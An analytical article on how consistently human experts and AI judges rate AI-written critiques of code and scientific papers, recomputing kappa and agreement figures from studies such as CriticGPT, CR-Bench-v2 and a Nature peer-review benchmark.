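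Some of the disagreement may also reflect uncertainty. If one contractor marks 7 for a fake problem and another marks 4 because they can't tell, the scores count as a disagreement in alpha, although only the first contractor has taken a position. The appendix does not state how the researchers measured the distance between two scores, so it is unclear how much such cases affect alpha.

### Which critique is better

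The chart of alphas does not include the overall score. To measure agreement on that score, McAleese and colleagues took pairs of critiques that two contractors had both scored and counted how often the contractors preferred the same one. They broke ties at random, which pulls the rate towards 50%. Contractors often disagreed, with low agreement on the ordinary low-rated code and significantly better agreement on code with planted bugs. These rates also appear only in a chart.

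The study reports an alpha for the mention question and a percentage, not corrected for chance, for the overall score. It supports the claims that contractors often disagree about quality and that they agree more about the known bug than about other attributes. It doesn't directly measure how much more they disagree about quality than about the bug.

Disagreement about the overall score is understandable because the grading criteria can conflict. McAleese and colleagues told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. They give the example of two critiques of one buggy program. The first correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the second makes no mistakes but raises only two minor quibbles. Accuracy favours the second critique and comprehensiveness favours the first, and the published instructions do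 not specify which should count for more.

A known bug can settle many such comparisons by making it obvious which critique found something important. McAleese and colleagues draw this conclusion from the higher agreement on planted bugs, and they may well be right, but the programs differed in more than the description:

- Contractors had looked for bugs that the critic missed at least some of the time, so two critiques of the same program often differed conspicuously, with one catching the bug and the other missing it. A rater may find such a pair easy even without the description.
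- Planted bugs were more severe on average than the natural bugs that contractors had detected, and catching a severe bug is a stronger reason to prefer a critique.
- The form for planted bugs had an extra question. The mention question came first and the overall score last, so a contractor who had just marked one critique 7 and another 1 for catching the bug had a ready-made reason to prefer the first.

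The natural bugs with descriptions are more comparable to the ordinary code, because in both sets ChatGPT had made the mistakes itself and a contractor had given the answer a low score. McAleese and colleagues report better agreement on comparisons that included a description than on those without one. But they had selected the described bugs because somebody had already explained them well, and if one contractor can explain a bug well, others can probably recognise it. To isolate the effect of the description, researchers would have to give the same critiques of the same code to two groups of contractors and show the description to only one group. McAleese and colleagues do not report such a test.

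Low agreement on individual pairs doesn't undermine the study's main results, which are averages over many comparisons. On natural bugs with descriptions, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. If raters' mistakes are random, they only pull such figures towards 50%. For example, if a new critic is better in 70% of pairs and raters pick the better critique 75% of the time, they will prefer the new critic in 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60% of pairs, which understates its lead. Shared biases, such as a liking for long critiques, are more dangerous because they don't average out.

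### What low agreement does to the critic

Training is more sensitive to disagreement than an average is. The reward model has to learn what makes one critique of a particular program better than another, and it learns this from individual labels. Suppose there is a preference that raters broadly share, and each rater reports it with probability $q$, independently of the other. Two raters then agree with probability

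$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

At 80% agreement, $q$ is about 0.89, so 11% of the labels are wrong. At 60% agreement, $q$ is only 0.72, and 28% of the labels are wrong.

McAleese and colleagues trained some versions of CriticGPT only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code, which had no planted bugs or reference descriptions. These versions performed so much worse in automated tests that the researchers did not pay people to evaluate them. The researchers suspect that lower agreement between raters led to a worse reward model, which led to a worse critic.

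The experiment fits that explanation, but it also fits others. The training data contained about 7,300 programs with planted bugs and 5,700 without, calculated by dividing the total lengths given in the paper by the average lengths. Unless the researchers collected replacements, leaving out the planted bugs removed more than half of the data. It also removed the hardest examples, and many unmodified answers contain no severe problem for a critic to learn from. The tests, which used GPT-4 in place of human raters, covered both planted and natural bugs, so a critic that had never trained on planted bugs was at a disadvantage on the planted ones. A better test would keep the programs and critiques the same and vary only how consistent the labels were.

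Better agreement would not have guaranteed better labels. In another experiment, CriticGPT criticised answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it alleged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. Part of the difference arises because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had objected to. But the difference also suggests that contractors who agreed an answer was flawless had sometimes missed the same flaw. Alternatively, some contractors may have accepted a flaw that wasn't there because the critique sounded confident.

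### Three developers and 60 review comments

Pereira and colleagues had three experienced developers, two software engineers and a technical director, label 60 comments for CR-Bench-v2, published in November 2026. The comments came from an AI reviewer, built on GPT-5.2, that reviews a pull request and then goes over its own review to look for bugs it missed. Each pull request had introduced a bug that developers later fixed, so the labelers could compare each comment with a description of the bug. They labeled each comment as a Bug Hit, Valid Suggestion or Noise.

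Pairs of developers gave the same label to between 48% and 75% of the comments. Two people choosing at random among three equally common labels would match a third of the time. Correcting for that gives agreement of (0.48 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.22, for the lowest pair and about 0.63 for the highest. These values are rough because the developers didn't use the labels equally often. The developer with the most uneven labels was about as uneven as someone who gives the three labels to 64%, 28% and 8% of comments. If both members of a pair used the labels in those proportions, they would match 49% of the time by chance, so 48% agreement would be no better than guessing. With only 60 comments, the 95% intervals for raw agreement are also wide, about 35–61% for the lowest pair and 64–86% for the highest.

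Pereira and colleagues do not print the three people's labels side by side, but they report how many people an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched on each comment, and how often exactly one of the four dissented. Together with the agreement between pairs, those figures imply the following counts:

| | AI judge matches the majority | AI judge does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three people agree | 17 | 12 | 29 |
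| The people split two to one | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| **Total** | 43 | 17 | 60 |

The two people who agreed least gave the same label to 29 of the 60 comments, and the third person agreed with them on all 29. On the other 31, the third person sided with one of the two. The "human majority" therefore matched the third person's labels on every comment. Pereira and colleagues report that the AI judge matched the majority on 71.7% of comments, which is also how often it matched this one colleague.

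The counts don't show which labels people disagreed about. Pereira and colleagues publish a breakdown by label only for the AI judge against the majority, where the most common error was to call a Bug Hit a Valid Suggestion. People may also have found those two labels hard to tell apart. One of the known bugs is in a function in the web framework Django that strips punctuation from the end of web addresses. The function counts characters in one version of the address, where `<` is a single character, but cuts another version, where `<` is written as `&lt;` and takes up four. A comment that explains this mismatch is clearly a Bug Hit, but one that only warns that the function may mishandle special characters could be a Bug Hit or a Valid Suggestion.

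Raters may agree even less on the boundary between Valid Suggestion and Noise. Pereira and colleagues had three AI models judge all the comments from each AI reviewer. For the reviewer whose comments the developers labelled, the judges' estimates of the share of known bugs it found ranged from 32% to 35%, but their estimates of the share of its comments that were useful ranged from 80% to 99%. For a reviewer built on the smaller GPT-5-mini, the ranges were 21–26% and 37–96%. Similar totals can hide disagreement about individual comments, and AI judges may not disagree about the same things as people. Still, these results are what one would expect if raters agree fairly well on whether a comment identifies the known bug but not on whether it is worth a developer's time. The judges' standard instructions reserved Noise for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful, so the second judgment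 depended partly on the judge's tolerance.

CR-Bench-v2 is consistent with the finding that raters agree well on mention questions. Its three labels combine a mention question with questions of correctness and usefulness, so disagreement about any of them lowers the same figure. Pereira and colleagues could isolate the mention question by merging Valid Suggestion and Noise and recalculating agreement on Bug Hit alone. Their results do show that a known bug doesn't guarantee agreement when raters must also judge a reviewer's other comments. A known flaw isn't always necessary for agreement either, since the scientists whom Kim and colleagues recruited agreed on 87.6% of their yes/no correctness labels for AI-written criticisms (a kappa of 0.47) without one.

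### Whether an AI judge can replace a developer

Pereira and colleagues collected the labels to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could replace the developers as a judge. The developers disagreed too often for a fixed standard such as 90% agreement to make much sense, so the team used the Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror published in 2025. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how well the AI and that person match the other two. Because the AI is cheaper than an expert, the researcher sets an allowance, ε, for how far it may fall short of the person. If the AI passes against at least half of the people, it counts as an acceptable substitute.

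Claude passed against none of the three people with an allowance of 0.2 or less, two at 0.3, and all three at 0.5. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the replacement is justified once the allowance reaches 0.3, and argue that expert labels are expensive enough to warrant it. An allowance of 0.3 seems generous, since it lets the AI do as well as the person it replaces on 30 percentage points fewer comments.

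The counts in the table suggest that Claude was about as good a stand-in as two of the three experts and clearly worse than the third. Against each of the two who agreed least with one another, it was behind by only one or two comments out of 60. It probably failed at 0.2 because 60 comments are too few to rule out a larger gap. Against the third expert, whose labels always matched the majority, it did as well on only 43 comments.

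Less reassuringly, the same table shows that Claude matched the majority on 26 of the 31 comments that divided the three people, but on only 17 of the 29 on which they were unanimous. The numbers are small, so chance may account for part of the difference. But if Claude's errors were mainly a matter of taste, they should be concentrated on the comments that divided people, and most were on the comments on which people agreed.

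Pereira and colleagues argue that 60 comments were enough because the results stopped changing once they used 50 or more. But they drew the smaller samples they tested from the same 60 comments, so samples of 50 shared most of their comments and were bound to give similar results. Testing whether the result is stable would require new comments.

### Sorting comments by what they are about

Agreement is often higher when raters only have to identify a comment's topic. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that tell AI coding agents how to behave in a software project. Two of them developed a list of 16 kinds of concern, such as missing information or outdated content, using about 300 pull requests. Both then labeled nearly all of the 1,200 pull requests with relevant comments, without seeing whether a human or an AI had written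 each comment.

Kappa was 0.918 for whether a comment raised any concern. It averaged 0.72 for which concern the comment raised, with lower values for a few categories that called for more judgement. It was 0.63 for whether a comment was about the instruction file, but automatic rules had already settled 91.8% of the comments, so the coders saw only the difficult ones that remained.

The 0.918 measures agreement on whether a comment alleges a flaw, which a coder can usually tell from the comment itself. It doesn't measure agreement on whether the flaw is real. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a human reviewer had confirmed that a file correctly called Java 21 the latest long-term-support version, but two AI reviewers objected that the latest was Java 25. The objection clearly raises a concern about accuracy. Yang and colleagues treat it as a fabrication, although Java 25 did come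 out as a long-term-support version in September 2025, after the human review but before the 2026 models objected. Two well-informed raters could disagree about whether the AI reviewers were correct, depending on which date they had in mind.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the concerns were correct. Two coders compared each concern with the project, the discussion and the web, and after settling their differences they rejected 25 of 1,987 as false. Yang and colleagues report no agreement figure for this step. High percentage agreement would have meant little with so few rejections, and it would be more useful to know how many of the 25 both coders had rejected independently.

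The same study includes a large-scale mention question, in which two people judged which of 1,912 concerns raised by human reviewers also appeared in reviews by three AI products. To count a match, a judge had to quote the passage that made the same point in the same direction. Again there is no agreement figure, but a second, stricter round of judging lowered the shares of concerns found from 3.9%, 3.2% and 1.3% to 3.5%, 2.9% and 1.2%. The ranking of the products stayed the same, though each had roughly a tenth fewer matches.

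Other studies report one agreement figure for several questions, although separate figures would be more informative. In *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (2025), two evaluators rated comments from five AI systems for readability, accuracy and whether they fitted the intended category of issue. Kappa was 0.74 on the 100 samples that both evaluated. Because this figure covers all three ratings, strong agreement on readability could hide weak agreement on accuracy. The definition of accuracy also combines whether a comment points out an issue clearly with whether it contains incorrect suggestions.

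Some of the highest published figures measure agreement between people and a model, not between people. In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), two authors labeled 200 comments by AI reviewers and a third settled their disagreements. The paper reports kappas between these human labels and GPT-5.1's of 0.86 for the type of issue, 0.89 for the nature of the comment (such as whether it recommends an action) and 1.0 for civility. The 1.0 is weak evidence of agreement because only 0.2% of all the comments in the study were uncivil, so a random 200 would be expected to contain fewer than one.

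Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026), in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, used the same scheme on 100 comments by human reviewers. Two authors discussed their differences until they agreed, and the researchers then compared the agreed labels with those from Llama-3.1-70B, an AI model. Kappa was 0.88 for type and 0.82 for nature, but 0.64 for clarity, which they scored from 1 to 10. Kappa for clarity rises to 0.97 with quadratic weights, which count small differences less than large ones. In both studies, people resolved their disagreements before the comparison with the model, so the results show that a model can reproduce agreed labels, but not how often people agreed before discussion.

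### Quality ratings with a shared checklist

People can also agree closely about quality if they share enough of a basis for judging it. In *CRScore* (2024), annotators rated code reviews from nine automated systems, along with human-written reference reviews, for conciseness, comprehensiveness and relevance. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.88, respectively. These values are high for questions that sound like matters of opinion, and comprehensiveness was one of the attributes on which OpenAI's contractors had agreed less well.

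Unlike those contractors, the annotators had a list to help them. For each code change, it gave claims that a good review might address, such as what the change does and what problems it might cause. A program had drafted the list, and the same annotators had already checked it. For Python, they judged about 84% of the drafted claims correct and 12% incorrect, and added missing ones. When rating the reviews, they used the corrected list and could set aside claims they found unnecessary.

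The list of claims turns much of a quality question into a series of mention questions. To rate comprehensiveness, an annotator can count how many of the listed claims the review covers, instead of first working out everything that might be wrong with the code. A single planted bug gives the annotator only one item to check, which may be why it helped OpenAI's contractors more with the mention question than with the question about missed problems.

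The checklist may explain only part of the agreement. The reviews come from nine systems of varying ability, so they differ widely in quality, and alpha tends to be higher when such differences are large. The checklist also narrows what "comprehensive" means. If it omits a serious bug, two annotators can agree perfectly that a review covers everything when both have overlooked that bug.

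## Scientists rating criticisms of research papers

Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who decided from their own expertise whether a criticism was right and then how much it mattered. They had no checklist or description of a known flaw. Because the same people answered both questions about the same criticisms, the study compares correctness with quality more directly than the studies of code do.

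### How the scientists worked

The 82 papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. Each paper's peer reviews were public, as was the version of the manuscript that the reviewers had seen. The researchers split the reports of up to three human reviewers per paper into separate criticisms. They also had three leading models from late 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, review the same manuscripts, with at most five criticisms per review. The models could read supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web. The humans and models produced 2,960 criticisms in total.

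Scientists picked papers they felt qualified to judge and spent about three hours on each. They were given written guidelines but had no calibration session, so nobody checked beforehand that they understood the questions the same way. They could tell which criticisms came from an AI, because those had a fixed format, with a main point followed by quoted evidence.

Scientists answered the questions in order (correctness, significance, evidence) and stopped at the first unfavourable answer. The levels of significance were:

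- "Significant" for an insightful point that would help improve the paper
- "Marginally Significant" for a point worth keeping in the review, such as a typo
- "Not Significant" for a point that the reviewer should have left out

The study's main results depend on these ratings. Scientists rated 82–86% of the AI models' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the human reviewer they rated best on each paper. But they rated the models' correct criticisms more significant on average. As a result, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms received the highest rating on all three questions, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer.

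### Agreement on the three questions

A second scientist independently rated all the criticisms of 27 papers, 908 in total. Kim and colleagues report agreement in three ways:

| Question and author of the criticism | Number rated twice | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, all | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Correctness, AI | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
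| Correctness, human | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Significance, all | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Significance, AI | 273 | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Significance, human | 470 | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Evidence, all | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Evidence, AI | 230 | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Evidence, human | 353 | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |

The researchers rely mainly on AC1 because most criticisms got the same answer on correctness and evidence, which lowers kappa. They conclude that judgements of correctness and evidence are largely consistent across scientists and that judgements of significance are the most subjective. Percent agreement supports this conclusion, but kappa does not, since it is slightly higher for significance than for correctness and lowest for evidence.

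For AI criticisms, kappa is much higher for correctness (0.47) than for significance (0.22), but for human criticisms it is much higher for significance (0.34) than for correctness (0.12). The overall kappas don't show this difference. Whether scientists agree more on correctness than on significance therefore depends on both the statistic used and who wrote the criticism.

The difference in kappa for correctness is probably too large to be due to chance. Treating the criticisms as independent gives 95% intervals of about 0.34 to 0.61 for AI criticisms and 0.01 to 0.22 for human ones. The true uncertainty is greater, because the 908 criticisms concern only 27 papers and one unusually strict scientist could affect the ratings of dozens of criticisms.

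Scientists agreed on the significance of about 60% of criticisms, whether AI or humans had written them, and AC1 is marginally higher for the AI ones. Kappa is lower for AI criticisms because scientists rated about two thirds of the correct ones "Significant", so they would often have agreed by chance. Human reviewers also listed typos and small queries, so their criticisms varied more in significance.

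### How often two scientists reject the same criticism

The published figures are enough to work out the joint verdicts on correctness. The 743 criticisms compared on significance are the ones that both scientists called correct. The scientists agreed on 85.8% of the 908, or 779, which leaves 36 that both rejected and 129 on which they split. Kim and colleagues confirm these totals in an appendix. The same subtraction gives the counts for each kind of author:

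| | AI criticisms | Human criticisms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "Correct" | 273 | 470 | 743 |
| Both say "Not Correct" | 25 | 11 | 36 |
| The scientists split | 42 | 87 | 129 |
| Agreement on "Not Correct" | 54% | 20% | 36% |

These counts reproduce the published kappas. For AI criticisms, 92 of the 680 labels are "Not Correct", or 13.5%. If both scientists used that label equally often, expected agreement is 0.135² + 0.865² = 0.766, and

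$$\kappa = \frac{0.876 - 0.766}{1 - 0.766} = 0.47$$

The same calculation gives 0.12 for human criticisms and 0.28 for all of them.

Of the 165 criticisms that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected only 36, made up of 25 of the 67 from AI and 11 of the 98 from humans. If each scientist had rejected the same number of criticisms at random, both would have rejected about six AI criticisms and five human ones. The scientists therefore agreed far more than expected by chance on which AI criticisms to reject, but only a little more than chance on which human ones.

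The comparison between AI and human reviewers also depends on whether rejections are counted by individual label or only when both scientists agree. Counting each label separately, scientists rejected 13.5% of AI criticisms and 9.6% of human ones, but both scientists rejected 7.4% of AI criticisms and 1.9% of human ones. If a joint rejection is better evidence of an error than a single one, the AI models made errors several times as often as the human reviewers, and the individual labels understate the gap.

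### Why scientists agree more about AI errors

Some AI errors are easy to confirm. In their comments, the scientists complained 37 times that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models. A scientist replied that the paper described the correction in lines 489–496, and anyone who finds it there will reject the criticism.

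Human reviewers often write comments that are hard to call true or false. One reviewer of a chemistry paper asked whether its authors would recommend a particular family of methods, and suggested that this could be an important application. A scientist might accept this as a sensible suggestion or reject it because it doesn't identify a flaw. The AI reviewers had to state a main point and support it with quotations, which gave the scientists something definite to check.

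A simpler reason may be that human reviewers made fewer false criticisms for the scientists to agree about. Suppose each scientist independently catches 90% of false criticisms and wrongly rejects 8% of sound ones. If 7% of AI criticisms and 2% of human ones are false, two such scientists would both reject about 21 of the AI criticisms and 13 of the human ones, close to the actual 25 and 11. Kappa would be 0.37 for AI criticisms and 0.15 for human ones. Much of the gap in agreement could therefore arise even if scientists were equally good at judging both.

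In this example, about half of the rejections of AI criticisms and about four in five rejections of human criticisms are mistakes. The real proportions are unknown because no answer key exists. But the example fits the data well enough that a single scientist's "Not Correct" rating of a human criticism deserves little trust.

### What "correct" means on the form

Some of the disagreement may come from the form's wording. Scientists answer the question "Is the main point of the criticism correct and clearly stated?" and must choose "Not Correct" if they have "any slight doubt" about any aspect of the main point. A scientist can therefore reject a criticism because it is false, because it is unclear or because they aren't sure.

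For example, this divided two experts judging a review of a paper about a blazar, a galaxy with a jet pointing towards Earth. The reviewer had criticised the calculation of the jet's power but misstated which formula the paper used. One scientist rejected the criticism. The other gave the reviewer credit for a broader concern, that formulas of this type come from low-frequency observations and the paper applied one to a high-frequency measurement. Both views are reasonable, although the instruction that every aspect must be correct favours the first.

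Scientists didn't always apply the rule about doubt, either. One said an AI criticism was worth discussing, but "I wouldn't say it is correct or incorrect." Another called four AI criticisms of one paper valid or reasonable while admitting to not being an expert in the analysis. Kim and colleagues list these comments under criticisms that scientists had accepted. A stricter scientist with the same knowledge could have rejected those criticisms.

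Asking raters separately about truth and clarity, with an "unsure" option for each, would show how much of their disagreement is about the science. The published ratings can't show this, so scientists may agree more on the facts than the kappa of 0.28 suggests.

### Significance as a yes/no question

Raters agreed 85.8% of the time on correctness and 59.9% on significance, but these figures are not directly comparable because the correctness question offers two answers and the significance question offers three. The published counts allow a fairer comparison.

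Of the 743 criticisms that both scientists called correct, both rated 299 "Significant", 91 "Marginally Significant" and 55 "Not Significant". They disagreed on the other 298. Both answered the evidence question for 583 criticisms, so both had rated those at least marginally significant. They agreed on 390 of the 583 and split between "Significant" and "Marginally Significant" on the other 193. In the remaining 105 disagreements, one scientist chose "Not Significant" and the other chose a higher level.

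Merging the top two significance levels leaves only the question of whether a correct criticism belongs in the review at all, which is how the form distinguishes "Not Significant" from the rest. The scientists agree on 638 of the 743 (583 + 55), or 85.9%, with a kappa of about 0.43 and an AC1 of about 0.81. For correctness, agreement is 85.8%, kappa is 0.28 and AC1 is 0.82. Scientists therefore agreed about as often on whether to keep a correct criticism as on whether a criticism was correct, and by kappa they agreed more.

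If the bottom two levels are merged instead, agreement on whether a criticism is really important is somewhere between 60% and 74%. The exact figure is unknown because the published counts don't show how many of the 105 disagreements were between the highest and lowest levels. Scientists seem to share a sense of what is too trivial to mention but often differ on whether a sound point is a major one.

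On the evidence question, scientists rarely called the evidence insufficient, and when one did, the other usually disagreed. Among the 390 criticisms that both scientists placed at the same level, either the highest or the second highest, both called the evidence insufficient for six and they split on 33. They therefore gave the same answer on 92% of these criticisms, but the other scientist agreed with only 12 of the 45 individual "insufficient" ratings (27%).

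### What the order of the questions hides

The comparison on significance leaves out the 165 criticisms that at least one scientist rejected, which could raise or lower agreement. Many of them may be difficult to interpret, and removing those would raise agreement on significance. But some are probably weak criticisms that both scientists would have placed at the bottom of the scale, and removing those narrows the range of ratings and tends to lower kappa.

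Two scientists with the same opinion of a criticism can also record it under different questions. One criticism by GPT-5.2 was that a particle physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. A scientist commented that this was true but irrelevant, because CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps such details internal and doesn't expect authors to publish them. One scientist could record that view as "Correct" but "Not Significant", while another could record it as "Not Correct", reasoning that following normal practice isn't a flaw. The study would then count a disagreement about correctness and drop the criticism from the comparison on significance.

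This may happen fairly often. The most common weakness scientists described in AI reviews, with 54 comments, was a failure to understand what a field accepts as normal. Kim and colleagues say that such criticisms are usually accurate by general standards, but that the AI misjudges how serious the problem is.

One way to avoid the selection is to count how often two scientists gave the same answers from beginning to end. They did so for 448 of the 908 criticisms (49%), even though they were experts matched to the subject. This count includes criticisms that both rejected, those that both called correct but not significant, and those on which they agreed about all three questions.

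### Comparing AI judges with scientists

Kim and colleagues used the doubly rated criticisms to test whether AI models could replace the scientists as raters. This would make it affordable to run PeerReview Bench, the team's benchmark of 78 papers for AI reviewers. The benchmark scores an AI reviewer on the share of its criticisms that an AI judge finds correct, significant and well evidenced, and on the share of good human criticisms that the reviewer also raises.

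On correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the first scientist on 87.9% of criticisms and the second on 85.3%, while the scientists matched each other on 85.8%. The researchers base their use of an AI judge on such results. But 88.9% of the scientists' own labels were "Correct", so a judge that called every criticism correct without reading it would match a scientist 88.9% of the time on average, more often than Claude or the other scientist did. It would also get an AC1 of about 0.88, higher than Claude's 0.86 and 0.82. Its kappa would be zero, but the researchers don't report kappas for the AI judges.

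The criticisms on which both scientists agreed are a better test of GPT-5.4. It rejected 23 of the 36 that both had rejected and only 41 of the 743 that both had accepted, so it can tell sound criticisms from false ones. However, the 13 false criticisms it accepted include 10 of the 25 from AI reviewers, which is a serious weakness in a judge of AI reviewers. In one of those 10, the reviewer claimed that a paper's statistical method was mathematically impossible, but both scientists knew that the method dealt with the problem.

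The AI judges agreed with one another about the significance of 85–89% of criticisms, but with the scientists about only 54–65%. The judges evidently share a standard that differs from the scientists'. Kim and colleagues say they have no direct evidence about which standard is closer to the truth, and high agreement among similar models doesn't provide any.

The researchers also asked the AI judges to predict the two scientists' combined verdict, including any disagreement, from ten possibilities. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 44.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 30.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.0%. The most common outcome, in which both scientists accepted a criticism but disagreed about its significance, accounted for 32.8% of cases, so always predicting it would have been right more often than two of the three models. It is therefore hard to save money by hiring a second scientist only for the criticisms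 that an AI expects to be controversial.

### Low agreement on human reviewers' criticisms

*CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) reports an even more pessimistic result. It tested how well AI models ground their criticisms in what a paper claims. For the test, experts rated weaknesses that human reviewers, not AI models, had found in papers rejected by NeurIPS, an AI conference. The experts' agreement on whether a weakness was valid was close to chance. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18 according to the text, but the table of results gives 0.13 and assigns the 0.18 to a question about how subjective the weakness was.

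The ratings come from a pilot in which five of the researchers, who were doctoral students or full-time researchers in AI, rated the weaknesses in five reviews. Reviews in the main dataset average 2.8 weaknesses each, so the pilot may have included only about 14. Alpha is very imprecise with so few weaknesses.

The rating scale also combines correctness with importance. A 1 means the weakness makes no sense or doesn't apply, a 3 means it is somewhat convincing, and a 5 means it is fully convincing and the authors would have to heavily revise or abandon the claim. An expert who thinks a weakness is entirely right but requires only a small change has no obvious score to give.

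The choice of reviews probably also made agreement harder. Ou and colleagues selected reviews that contained words such as "convincing" or "unsupported", then looked for passages that disputed a specific claim. Such passages are often about how much evidence is enough. One reviewer wanted results for more methods "for a more comprehensive comparison". Experts could easily judge that request differently even if they agreed on what the paper had shown.

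The same experts agreed much better on whether a weakness concerned novelty (alpha 0.78) and on whether it concerned related work (alpha 0.52). Both can usually be recognised from the reviewer's words, as can the topics that Yang and colleagues' coders identified in comments on code. But alpha was only 0.18 for whether the reviewer had offered evidence against a claim rather than calling its support insufficient, and zero for whether the weakness concerned clarity.

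These results are consistent with the kappa of 0.12 for whether human criticisms of *Nature* papers were correct. The corresponding kappa for AI critiques was 0.47, so the results don't show that experts disagree as much about those.

### Higher agreement on whole AI reviews

Experts can agree well on the quality of AI-written reviews when the reviews differ enough. In *TADDLE*, Duan and Li (2026) had 18 experts rate AI-written reviews of machine learning papers on a five-point scale. Two people independently rated 90 of the reviews, and their scores were identical for 58% and within one point for 97%. Weighted kappa was 0.73 with quadratic weights, which give 94% credit for a one-point difference, and 0.56 with linear weights, which give 75%.

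The scale has a pass mark of 4, and reviews below it count as deficient. This turns the scores into a yes/no question that is easier to compare with the ratings by Kim and colleagues:

| | Whole AI reviews: acceptable or deficient | Single criticisms: correct or not correct |
|---|---|---|
| Number rated twice | 90 | 908 |
| Both give the favourable answer | 55 | 743 |
| Both give the unfavourable answer | 21 | 36 |
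| The raters split | 14 | 129 |
| Percent agreement | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Agreement on the unfavourable answer | 75% | 36% |

Raw agreement is almost the same for the single criticisms and the whole reviews, but kappa is more than twice as high for the whole reviews. One reason is that Duan and Li deliberately included many bad reviews. They told the AI models to write each review in one of nine roles. Three were competent reviewers and six had a particular fault, such as misreading figures, belittling the paper's contributions or offering no useful suggestions. The models didn't always follow these roles, and raters judged the review rather than the role, but raters still called 31% of the reviews deficient. In the ratings of single criticisms, only 11% of the labels were unfavourable.

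A wider spread of quality is enough to explain the difference in kappa. The imaginary raters described earlier catch 90% of bad items and wrongly reject 8% of good ones. If 28% of the items are bad, they agree 84% of the time and kappa is 0.63. If only 4% are bad, they agree 85% of the time, but kappa is 0.26. Both results are very close to the published ones, even though the raters are equally skilled.

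Spread may not be the whole explanation. Raters of a whole review can form an impression from many points, so misjudging one point may not change the score. Duan and Li also defined each level of the scale in some detail. They acknowledge that raters may have picked up on subtle traces of the assigned roles, which reviews in ordinary use wouldn't contain. A fair test would have the same raters score AI reviews written without assigned faults.

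Agreement varied widely between faults in the same 90 reviews, which spread can't explain. Raters who scored a review below 4 also marked what was wrong with it. Kappa was 0.94 for hostile or unprofessional language, 0.70 for unsupported claims, 0.55 for bias and only 0.38 for factual errors about the paper. Two other faults, carelessness and a lack of constructive advice, were too rare for their kappas to mean much.

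The published figures imply that both raters flagged the same eight reviews for hostility and split on only one. A rater can recognise hostility from the review alone, but has to compare the review with the paper to find a factual error. Both raters flagged ten reviews for factual errors and split on 19. Some of these splits arose because one rater had passed the review and so marked no faults. But the raters disagreed on whether to pass a review in only 14 cases, so in at least five of the 19 splits, both considered the review deficient and still disagreed about whether it contained a factual error.

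## Judging critiques of mathematics and reasoning

Mathematics should be the easiest subject in which to settle whether an alleged flaw is real, because a step in a proof either follows from the previous steps or doesn't. Few researchers have checked whether people agree in these judgments. The main direct evidence on critiques of mathematics and reasoning comes from two studies published in 2023 and 2024, and neither reports agreement on mathematics separately. There is better data on agreement for a related task, in which experts grade AI-written proofs and identify their errors.

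### People scoring critiques

In *CRITICEVAL* (2024), a benchmark with nine tasks, four of them in mathematics and coding, three people scored critiques by several AI models. The raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.79 for critiques of a single answer and 0.77 for critiques that compared two answers.

These are Spearman correlations, which measure whether raters put the critiques in the same order. If one rater gives three critiques 4, 6 and 8 and another gives them 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1, even though they never give the same critique the same score. As with kappa, a wide spread of quality tends to raise the correlation, and here the critics ranged from GPT-4 to models with 6 billion parameters. So 0.79 doesn't mean raters agreed on 79% of critiques, and it can't be compared with a kappa.

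A shared standard probably helped too. The people who scored comparisons followed the same protocol as the AI judge, GPT-4, which scores each critique against a reference critique worth 8 out of 10. One published case shows how much a reference can matter. A chatbot answered a request for koldskål, a Danish dessert, with a long, repetitive list of mostly vegetables, and a one-sentence critique said that the recipe was missing. GPT-4 gave this critique an 8 without the reference and a 2 with it. Two people with different ideas of how much a critique should cover could differ by as much.

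Raters whose scores are close can also be making the same mistake. In another example, a user asked how to detail a car, which means to clean it thoroughly, and the chatbot told them to take the engine apart. The critique called this a comprehensive guide and recommended washing the car first. The three raters roughly agreed, giving the critique 6, 5 and 4, although it did not mention that the chatbot had misunderstood the question.

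The correlations pool all nine tasks, but human scores may have been more consistent on the four mathematics and coding tasks. AI models' scores for the critiques had an average correlation with human scores of 0.23 on those four tasks and 0.03 on the other five. Noisy human scores are harder to predict, so the higher correlation may mean that the human scores were less noisy. The instructions may be the reason, since they told annotators to check only correctness in mathematics and code but listed five criteria for chat, including readability and detail.

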